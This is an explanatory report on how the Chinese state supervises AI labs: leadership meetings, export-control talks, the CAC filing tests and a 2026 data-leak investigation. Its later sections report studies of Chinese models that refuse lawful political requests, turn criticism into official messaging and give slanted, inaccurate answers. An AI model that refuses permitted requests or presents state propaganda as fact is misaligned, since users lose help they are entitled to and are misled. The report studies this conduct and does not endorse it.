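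Xi himself mostly made promises. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), he said private firms would have equal access to resources such as finance, fair competition and legal protection. In return he asked entrepreneurs to be patriotic, build up their businesses and contribute to China's modernisation. He also warned that companies that broke the law would not escape investigation. In the Wenxuecity account, he said that whatever the Party centre has decided must be carried out in full. He was talking about policies to help private companies, so he was mainly pressing officials rather than businesses.

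### The export talks of June and July 2026

The commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others over roughly the month before Reuters reported on them on 8 July 2026. Officials from the NDRC also attended. Reuters' three unnamed sources were not authorised to speak to the press, and in the version published in The Straits Times, Reuters does not say whether they worked for the state or the firms. Neither the two government bodies nor the three named companies answered Reuters' questions.

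The three people did not all describe the same things:

| What they described | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Talks about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three |
| Limits that could cover open models as well as closed ones | Two |
| A scope still under discussion, with limits that might apply only to future models | Two |
| Making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law | One |
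| New restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups | One (the same person) |

The only evidence for the two harshest ideas is therefore one person's account. It was unclear when or whether any limits would take effect, and Reuters could not find out how they would work.

One possible design had come from outside the talks, at a roundtable on open-source AI that Chinese legal experts held in May. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open tools and a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or not be released publicly. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* rightly treats this as an unofficial proposal, since there is no evidence that the ministry had taken it up.

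These ideas all concern who may obtain a model, its underlying technology or a share in the company. A rule like the one for the most sensitive models would require state approval for a release or ban it outright, but the lab would still decide what to train.

The officials' motives bear more directly on whether the state is directing the labs. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic built for cybersecurity professionals. They feared that it could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said publicly that China needs its own Mythos, though he has a commercial reason to want such a programme because his company sells security products to the government. If officials had told Z.ai or Alibaba to build one, that would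 clearly be direction, but no one has reported that they did.

### What could the firms influence?

Reuters did not report what the companies said in reply, but officials would have needed their help to settle several of the undecided points. When the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A Chinese ministry that wanted to avoid the same result would have to ask the labs how they could tell foreign customers from domestic ones, and how much business they would lose.

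Open-weight models are even harder to restrict, because a lab cannot confine a model to one country once anyone can download it. A lab could argue that a limit on open models would drive away foreign developers while protecting few secrets, or that any limit should exempt models already released. Officials might accept that, especially since two sources said the limits might apply only to future models. Firms could plausibly affect a rule's scope and timing this way, but they would have found it much harder to keep the subject off the agenda, because the ministry had called the talks.

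The October draft export list left a gap for programming interfaces, and labs with paying customers abroad would have welcomed it. Lobbying may explain the gap, but officials might also have chosen it on their own because they thought foreign access through these interfaces was too hard to police or too valuable to lose.

### Enlisted or courted?

Some observers take an invitation to a symposium as a sign that the state has enlisted a lab in its plans. ChinaTalk argued more cautiously in January 2025 that Liang's invitation was political recognition of DeepSeek's importance, which could bring state-backed investment and government contracts but also closer scrutiny and "golden shares", small state holdings that carry special rights. A state-backed fund did buy into DeepSeek the following year, but this does not show that the symposium led to the investment.

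The other reading is that the state was trying to win over companies it does not run. Business confidence was still weak after the crackdown that began in 2020, and DeepSeek's success had helped set off a rally in Chinese shares in Hong Kong. Xi's symposium was an attempt to build on that good news, according to PolicyCN's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise*. Geopolitechs noted that the Supreme People's Court published six model cases on protecting companies' reputations at almost the same time. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, also sees the meeting as an effort to encourage private investment and show that private firms were driving innovation.

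The symposia are better explained as officials courting founders than as officials assigning them work. Each founder was invited after his lab had succeeded. Yan had just taken MiniMax public, and Yang's Moonshot had recently raised at least $700 million and released one of the world's strongest open models. Officials who wanted to assign work would have had more reason to invite founders before a project began than after it succeeded. Attendance is also a poor test of state control, because the heads of private and state-owned companies attend the same meetings. In January 2026, Yan and the chairman of the state-owned State Grid both spoke at a meeting where Li gave a speech.

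Officials who court a company may still want something from it later, and they had more power than the founders they invited. Liang turned down a summit in Paris in February 2025 but sat in the front row at a meeting with Xi that same month. A founder who has accepted a public honour may also find it more awkward to refuse a private request later. The readouts could not show this kind of pressure even if it were common.

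In the export talks, the ministry was preparing to regulate Alibaba and wanted to discuss how. It was not honouring the company or, as far as the sources described, giving it work to do, so neither reading fits well. The talks were a step towards ordinary supervision and could lead to some new approval powers.

### Has a meeting changed a lab's plans?

There is no documented case of a founder changing a lab's research or release plans after any of these meetings.

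DeepSeek is the best comparison because Liang described his aims before and after he met the leaders. In July 2024 he said the goal was still artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most valuable work. DeepSeek was releasing all its models openly and avoiding building apps, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile carried by Fidelity.

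Liang Wenfeng said much the same to investors in May 2026. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) summarises a leaked transcript of his remarks, which an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed was genuine. He ruled out work on video generation and 3D, which he thought had little to do with intelligence. He regarded products for consumers and businesses as by-products, and said a full turn to commercial work was a long way off. He put robots that could work in the physical world last on his timetable, after models that keep learning and models that improve themselves. His plan shows little sign of the premier's push for AI in factories.

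Liang was trying to raise money at the time, so he had reason to sound sure of his course. He may also have left out requests from officials that he did not want investors to hear about. Still, he made specific commitments that outsiders can check against what DeepSeek does. One was that even its strongest model would be open, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He said this shortly before the export talks began, so if DeepSeek later withheld its best model, it would be reasonable to ask whether officials had stepped in.

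Moonshot's behaviour also gives no sign of a change. In July 2026, three months after Yang met the premier and within days of the Reuters story, it launched Kimi K3, which it described as the world's largest open-source model (Fortune, 2026). This evidence is limited because Reuters did not name Moonshot among the companies at the export talks, and no limits were yet in force.

Outsiders can't tell whether a lab cancelled a model because a minister intervened or because a training run failed. Gradient Flow suggests watching how the major labs release their next models. But one closed release would be weak evidence of state direction, since Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were already keeping some models closed before the talks. Stronger evidence would be, for example, a lab breaking a public promise soon after a meeting and someone who attended explaining why.

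## How does a model get permission to serve the Chinese public?

A lab that wants to offer a chatbot in mainland China has to file it with the CAC, and in practice it cannot launch until the CAC accepts the filing. The lab first tests the model against a list of 31 risks, and officials then run their own tests. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the procedure, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The procedure does not cover models that a lab trains for research or offers only abroad.

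### How a register became a test

The procedure grew out of rules for online news. Those rules required news services to assess any new feature that could sway public opinion and send the report to the CAC, according to an article on Mondaq. In March 2022 the CAC added a register of recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees next. A company had to enter its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, according to the text quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The register was a form of supervision, since a company could enter these details after its service was already running.

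Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures applied this register and a security assessment to generative AI, as the Han Kun lawyers 解石坡 and 赵攀 explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). Article 17 does not mention officials testing the model or a lab having to wait for an answer.

Regulators based a second, much harder procedure on that wording. ChinaTalk found that algorithm filing was largely a formality, while filing a large model involved several rounds of direct testing by the authorities. It also noted that regulators had no separate name for the harder procedure, which its sources described as poorly formalised and constantly changing. Local governments have since distinguished the two more clearly. Guangzhou's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, for example, treats the two filings as separate procedures.

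The CAC's main power over the labs' products therefore comes more from practice than from the text of the Measures. Article 17 sets no deadline for officials, so a lab that thought they were taking too long would have little basis in the article for a complaint.

### From application to filing number

Suppose Lantern, the invented start-up in Chengdu, has trained its own model and wants to release a chatbot. Its first step is algorithm filing, which, according to Guangzhou's guide, requires a signed commitment, a statement of how the company meets its safety responsibilities, a self-assessment and a summary for publication. According to Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a corporate group can choose the subsidiary that controls the algorithm to do the filing, which would suit a company like Alibaba.

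Lantern then applies to Sichuan's provincial internet office to file the model. It has to hand over its safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data, according to the compliance consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. Lantern runs and writes up the assessment itself, so officials begin with the company's own account of its model.

The provincial office reviews the application and sends it up to the national CAC. Officials question the model themselves during the review, and if they don't like the answers, Lantern has to fix the model and try again. Once the national CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list with a filing number. Lantern must then show the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

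### What the model has to pass

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. AGORA's copy of that document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already required providers to assess their own services and submit the report when filing. The "T" in "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but according to its introduction it supports filing and testing, so a lab that ignored it would be unlikely to get a filing number.

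At least three of the firms that have to pass the tests helped to write them. The drafting organisations include DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but not Zhipu or Moonshot. The list does not show how much influence any company had.

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of what the standard calls socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are harms to other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medicine. No item specifically covers a model's ability to find flaws in software or help someone make a weapon, although officials could probably treat such abilities as a threat to national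 security.

The first tests concern training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, the lab must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collecting the data. That phrase covered 11 types of illegal and nine types of unhealthy information in TC260-003, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. In the 2025 standard, it mainly covers the 29 risks in the first four groups, which include copyright infringement. Taken literally, the rule bars a lab from training on a website if more than 5 percent of the content infringes copyright.

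The lab then filters everything it has collected. An inspector checks by hand at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

The rule on personal information is stricter. In a further sample of 4,000 items, any personal information must be covered by the person's consent or another legal basis. A single name without such a basis could fail a dataset that is allowed to contain 160 items of illegal content. A lab that trains on a large part of the web would probably have to rely heavily on legal grounds other than consent. CSET writes in the introduction to its translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese labs compete.

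To test the model's answers, the lab next writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and updates them at least once a month. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks about core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the lab can choose what the other 870 are about. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly.

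Finally, the lab writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model that avoids every political question will fail.

### One model that fails and one that passes

Lantern's engineers are nervous about the review, so they train their first version to refuse anything that sounds political. It gives very few bad answers but fails because it refuses too many ordinary questions about Chinese history. They retrain it to answer more of these questions, and the second version passes even though it gives more bad answers than the first. The results here are invented, but the samples and pass marks come from the standard.

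| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Clean training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Safe answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Safe answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 96.4% | 92.9% |
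| Refuses what it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| Refuses what it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Result | | | Fails | Passes |

The first version failed the output test because it refused 24 of the 300 questions it should have answered, and the limit is 15. A model has to pass every part of the test, so high scores on the other parts cannot make up for this.

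Chance also affects the result when samples are this small. A model that wrongly refuses 4 percent of all such questions, which is within the limit, would still refuse more than 15 out of 300 about one time in seven. Lantern can reduce this risk by testing a larger sample. It could also write easier questions, which is presumably one reason officials ask their own.

### Does the test reach into training?

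The 90 percent mark applies to the model's unfiltered output, so Lantern has to train the model to give acceptable answers and can't rely on added software to remove bad ones. The standard also requires labs to treat output safety as one of the main measures of a model's quality during training. Labs that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, though the standard gives no ratio.

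These rules affect how a lab trains any model meant for the Chinese public, and may well change how the model answers political questions. They don't specify what the model should be good at. Lantern could build a coding agent, a medical adviser or a story writer and face nearly the same questions. Under the definitions used here, the state is supervising training and has approval power over the launch. The CAC has also reportedly told companies which chips to avoid, which is a deeper intervention in the labs' work than anything in the filing tests.

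### Apps built on someone else's model

A company can use a lighter procedure, called registration, if its app directly calls a model already on the list, for example through a programming interface. The local internet office handles registration without sending the case to Beijing. The company still has to show which model it uses, so users and inspectors can trace the app back to a filing.

A company that downloads open weights and runs them itself may not qualify for registration. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company needs the full filing if it developed, fine-tuned or independently deployed the model. AppInChina sells help with such applications, so it isn't a neutral source, but the distinction makes sense because officials can ask DeepSeek to fix a model on its own servers, but not a copy that a hospital has altered and runs itself.

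### How long it takes and how many get through

Beijing city officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, puts filing at three to six months and registration at two to three months. The officials want the city to look quick, while a consultancy has a reason to make the process sound hard. Beijing also has the most practice with filings, so labs elsewhere would probably wait longer than the city's average.

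Labs don't seem to have to repeat this wait for every new version, which would be a serious handicap even if it took only two months each time. After an important update, the standard calls only for labs to repeat their in-house assessment. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new filings but only one change to an existing filing, and Chinese labs update their models far more often than that. Some of the new filings may be new versions of old services, but labs probably release most updates under a filing number they already have.

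The list is growing quickly. It had 748 services at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 497 were added in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew even faster, from 435 to 955 over the same ten months. Local offices registered 133 apps in July and August, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 224 in September and October.

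Beijing had 325 filed services by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The 1,245 entries on the national list are services, and China has far fewer frontier models than that. Apple's AI features for tablets and laptops completed filing in November, according to a headline on 第一财经.

These totals show that the CAC lets a great many products through, but they leave out the applications it rejected, which it does not publish, and the companies that never applied because they expected to fail.

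### What a lab can do without filing

Regulators deliberately changed the draft of the Interim Measures so that Article 2 exempts research and any service not offered to the mainland public. The draft applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, but the final version dropped "develops", according to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final version also covers only companies that serve the public directly.

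Under the Measures, a lab can therefore begin a training run without telling the CAC, however much computing power the run uses. It can train a model that would fail every test in the standard, study it and delete it. The first official test can come months after the lab has made its most important decisions about data, size and design.

The exemption does not cover every case. Under the national standard, a lab that sells access to its model through a programming interface counts as a provider, even if it has no chatbot. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, also require some companies that only supply the technology to file their algorithms, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The ethics committees now required by the industry ministry's rules can also look at research the CAC never sees.

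The Measures also mostly don't cover weights released abroad, because publishing them on a foreign website doesn't generate text for people in China. A lab could put its weights online for foreign developers while its Chinese chatbot was still waiting for a filing number. It might still need permission from MOFCOM under separate export rules.

The filing tests can still affect the models that foreigners download. Training a large model twice is expensive, so a lab that wants to serve both markets has good reason to train one model that will pass in China and publish the same weights. The Measures also let it prepare two versions from one base model, which would cost much less than two full training runs.

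The exemption doesn't help foreign companies that serve people in China from abroad. If their services break Chinese rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against them, which in practice can mean blocking, as CMS explains.

### New duties since 2025

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Beijing's internet office now reminds companies of this duty when it announces new filings. In February 2026, regulators cracked down on false information that had no AI label, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊*, a bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

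Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the CAC's list included one such service by the end of October. The list also now includes models that run on a phone, which are subject to the rules even when they run offline. The national standard requires these models to have a built-in module that checks answers against keywords and keeps safety logs. The phone must be able to upload those logs or let someone export them.

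An amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026. It provides for state support for AI research and computing, calls for better ethics rules and risk monitoring, and raises the fines for serious breaches of network security. It doesn't require labs to get approval to train a model.

China still had no general AI law in early December 2026. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan contained only a vaguer promise to work on AI legislation. In July 2026 the NDRC said it would speed up work on an AI law, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊*. A general law could matter more to frontier labs than all the other additions, because it would not have to keep the exemption for research. If it required labs to report large training runs or get approval for them, the state would gain a power over research that the Interim Measures do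 not give it.

The technical committee behind the filing standard now also addresses risks beyond content. In September 2026 it published the third version of its AI safety framework, which categorizes AI risks and recommends ways to address them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The recommendations don't bind the labs, but TC260-003 also began as a technical document and later became the basis for a national standard.

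### How the CAC enforces the rules

App stores can do some of the CAC's enforcement by making unfiled apps hard to install. In July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. It told their developers that they lacked a licence required in China, 解石坡 and 赵攀 report.

The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In the first stage of one in 2026, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to the July bulletin. The CAC's two lists together had only 1,843 services and apps at the end of August, so most of the 14,000 products can't have been on either. Most of this enforcement probably fell on small operators rather than the frontier labs.

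### The September 2026 investigation

In September 2026 the CAC summoned seven large AI companies and began investigating two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Many outlets repeated the story, but none appears to have confirmed it independently.

The investigation began with a 154-page report published on 10 September by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In it, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies (Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime) of passing customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and Anthropic forbids it.

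Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges and attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot and over 12 million to DeepSeek. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. These accusations come from a competitor, though one in a good position to see the traffic.

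The CAC seems to have worried most about what the requests contained. According to ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026), some came from real users who did not know their questions were going to an American company, and some included information about military sites. Sputnik reported in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026) that CAC staff visited DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was. Officials feared the labs had exposed military, police and company data. Other AI companies began internal checks, according to Rahmoune (2026), in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*.

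None of these reports names the law involved. Sputnik refers to China's data security rules, and ynet to its laws on transferring data. Several laws would fit. The Data Security Law restricts the export of "important data", and the Personal Information Protection Law generally requires companies to get a person's separate consent before sending their information abroad. The CAC relied on both when it fined Didi in 2022. Article 11 of the Interim Measures also forbids providers from unlawfully passing on what users type. If some of the material was secret, the labs could face much more serious charges under the state secrets law.

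The labs may also have broken the filing rules. If Moonshot's chatbot sent a question to Claude and showed the user Claude's answer, the user was talking to a model the CAC had never tested, under another model's filing number. The tests are worthless if a lab can swap the model afterwards without telling the CAC. But none of the reports mentions a filing breach as a reason for the investigation.

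The CAC's choice of targets also suggests that it was not mainly trying to change how the labs train their models. Alibaba's alleged copying was more than six times as large as Moonshot's, yet the CAC concentrated on the two labs whose cases in Anthropic's report contained the most worrying examples of user data. If officials had wanted to stop Chinese labs from depending on American models, they would probably have started with Alibaba. American agencies had claimed on 8 September that Beijing might know about the copying, which would also explain a lack of interest in it, but this was an accusation against a rival government.

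The CAC had not decided on a penalty when The Information published its story on 22 September, and no outcome appears to have become public by early December. The case didn't stop the National AI Fund from appearing among DeepSeek's registered shareholders eight weeks after the story.

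## How much does political content review change the models?

Chinese models refuse or slant a large share of their answers about Chinese politics. They show no sign of a comparable loss of performance in mathematics, code or science, and there is little evidence that content review has held back a frontier model since the first approvals in 2023. Labs also seem to restrict more than the published filing tests require, so the labs as well as the state decide what the models say.

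### Where the limits enter

A lab can leave political material out of the training data. It can also fine-tune the model, training it further on example answers until it refuses certain questions or answers them in a preferred way. The company running the app can add a filter, a separate program that blocks some questions and answers. Choices about data and fine-tuning shape the weights, so they affect everyone who downloads the model, but the filter stays on the company's servers and isn't part of the download.

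The CAC has pressed companies on both data and filters. It said that during a 2025 campaign, the AI company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, while 360 and another firm got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Pan and Xu quote this account in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

The state can also influence training data without contacting a lab, because the Chinese-language web is full of state media. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that researchers saw the same pattern in two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. A gap between a model's Chinese and English answers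 is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a Chinese lab has censored the model.

### Telling the filter from the model

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) give the clearest view of the filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese apps in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the apps and their servers. When they asked who leads China, Qwen's model answered normally, naming Xi Jinping. The server sent that answer to the app, which then filtered it out and showed a content warning instead.

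Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's app blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. These figures count only visible blocks, so Doubao may have given evasive answers instead.

Filters can also affect developers who use a model through a programming interface. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes DeepSeek's interface returning the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. In 2026, Moonshot's own interface refused 20 financial questions sent to Kimi K2.6, but the model answered all of them through another company's service, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026).

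Downloaded weights come without the company's filter, so any restriction must come from training. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censors and gave them to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13 percent of them, which suggests that much of the restriction came from R1's later training rather than from gaps in the original data. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the prompts based on R1's refusals.

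Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that GLM-Z1, a small Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate English answers to 32 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, but in Chinese refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The model had learned the facts, so missing training data cannot explain those refusals.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* found almost no language gap in three Chinese chatbots, which gave nearly identical refusals and official answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. App filters may explain why this result differs from those of other studies. Ablove and colleagues found that the apps' filters blocked similar shares of questions in each language. DeepSeek's, for example, blocked 35 percent in English and 38 percent in simplified Chinese. A chatbot with such a filter could look equally censored in every language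 even if the underlying model is not.

### What tests of 2026 models show

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. When asked in English to help organise a petition, Kimi gave a practical plan for a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed to official channels.

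The four models refused 86 percent of English prompts set in China, 24 percent of those set in the foreign country and 29 percent of those set in the invented one. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, but only 23 percent of the time, compared with zero for the foreign country.

The Chinese models most often refused requests to mobilise people. They refused 60 percent of these requests, compared with 33 percent of requests to express a political opinion. Even when the mobilisation supported the government, they refused 54 percent of the time. This resembles the older pattern of censorship on Chinese social media, where censors were more likely to remove posts that could mobilise people than posts that only criticised officials.

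When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models gave heavily qualified answers or sent the user to official channels in 23 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would miss these deflections. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from the models' weights and how much from filters.

Slanted answers are harder to spot than refusals, and in Alibaba's smaller models they have become more common. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,708 trials on nine downloadable models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. In most trials the researchers showed a model a picture and asked for a description, and in others they named a person or event. They counted an answer as slanted if it advanced the government's account,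 for example by describing tanks on Chang'an Avenue in 1989 as a military parade. Slanted answers made up 16 percent of responses in Chinese and 6 percent in English.

The results for four successive Qwen models were:

| Model | Refused outright | Advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

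Frank saw something similar in text. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused a quarter of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but their answers followed the Party's line so closely that they got the worst possible score.

Both studies used AI models to grade the answers, and the graders erred in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues' graders missed more than half of the slanted answers that human experts identified, while Frank's found two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The models tested were also far smaller than Alibaba's best. Still, two separate teams found the same shift from refusing to answer to giving slanted answers.

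The filing tests may have encouraged that shift, since they penalise both needless refusals and answers that harm the national image. A model that can neither refuse nor contradict the official account can do little except repeat it. Neither study tested this explanation, and newer models may simply be more fluent.

Models from different labs can still answer very differently under the same rules. In Chinese, 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to Frank's questions contained propaganda and 3 percent were accurate. None of the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B contained propaganda, and 88 percent were accurate. These tests used downloaded weights rather than the services the CAC reviews, so Zhipu may have relied more on filters. But the gap suggests labs have a lot of room in how they comply.

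### What older tests found

In a peer-reviewed study in PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five foreign ones from 2023 and 2025. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent and an early Zhipu model 10 percent, while no foreign model refused more than 3 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

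The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were just weaker. The gap between the two groups of models was also larger than the gap between languages, so Chinese-language data can't explain all of it. Pan and Xu think companies restricted their models to comply with the rules, but caution that their comparison doesn't prove it.

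The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did. For V3.1, the newest of the three, the rate was 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI isn't neutral, since the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance, but the academic studies found a similar pattern.

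### Does review make models worse or later?

DeepSeek tightened its political limits and improved its model at the same time. R1-0528, the May 2025 update to R1, was the most strictly controlled model the company had released, according to China Media Project (2025), which used data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai. CAISI's scores for the two versions are:

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 |
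| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 72.6 | 81.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 25.4 | 44.6 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was also both censored and highly capable. CAISI found it roughly as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, matching about 26 percent of Party talking points, yet it was the most capable Chinese model at the time. It narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on the SMT mathematics test.

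Both models might have scored higher without political training, so neither case proves that it leaves general performance unharmed. But any general loss was too small to prevent large gains. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with the political examples and once without, and compare the scores.

Chinese models still trailed American ones in 2026. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest (97 percent to 100) but scored far lower on a test of translating software between programming languages (44 percent to 78). Content review is an unlikely cause of the gap, because training a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen would probably not damage its coding while leaving its mathematics nearly intact.

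The best-documented effect is small. The financial study recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese companies' models, or 0.08 percent, while no other model refused anything. The main trigger was a Chinese leader's name in the documents the model had to read. A bank might still dislike a system that occasionally won't read an annual report. Labs must also pay staff to write test questions and check data, but how much this costs them is speculation.

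The claim that review slows frontier research is so far speculation. Evidence of delay comes mostly from when the review system was new. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba got approval for their first public chatbots in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, though they spent part of that time building the models. Moonshot, founded that year, had a chatbot out by October. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, which would have been difficult if each release had needed a new two-month review.

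### Do labs censor more than they have to?

Labs probably go further than the published tests require. The Chinese models tested by Liu and colleagues refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. When the researchers asked the models to classify such requests, the three that completed the task labelled 95 percent of them correctly as not mobilising anyone. The models therefore did not refuse because they were unable to tell criticism from organising.

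Some restrictions reach subjects that have little to do with China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that, when asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in other countries, Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek left out key information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to CEPA, an American think tank. DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

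Caution would explain much of this. A lab risks punishment if its model gives a forbidden answer about a protest, but loses very little if the model needlessly refuses to discuss a petition, unless the filing tests include that question. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, but they can't rule out that ordinary safety training or slanted data made the models overcautious.

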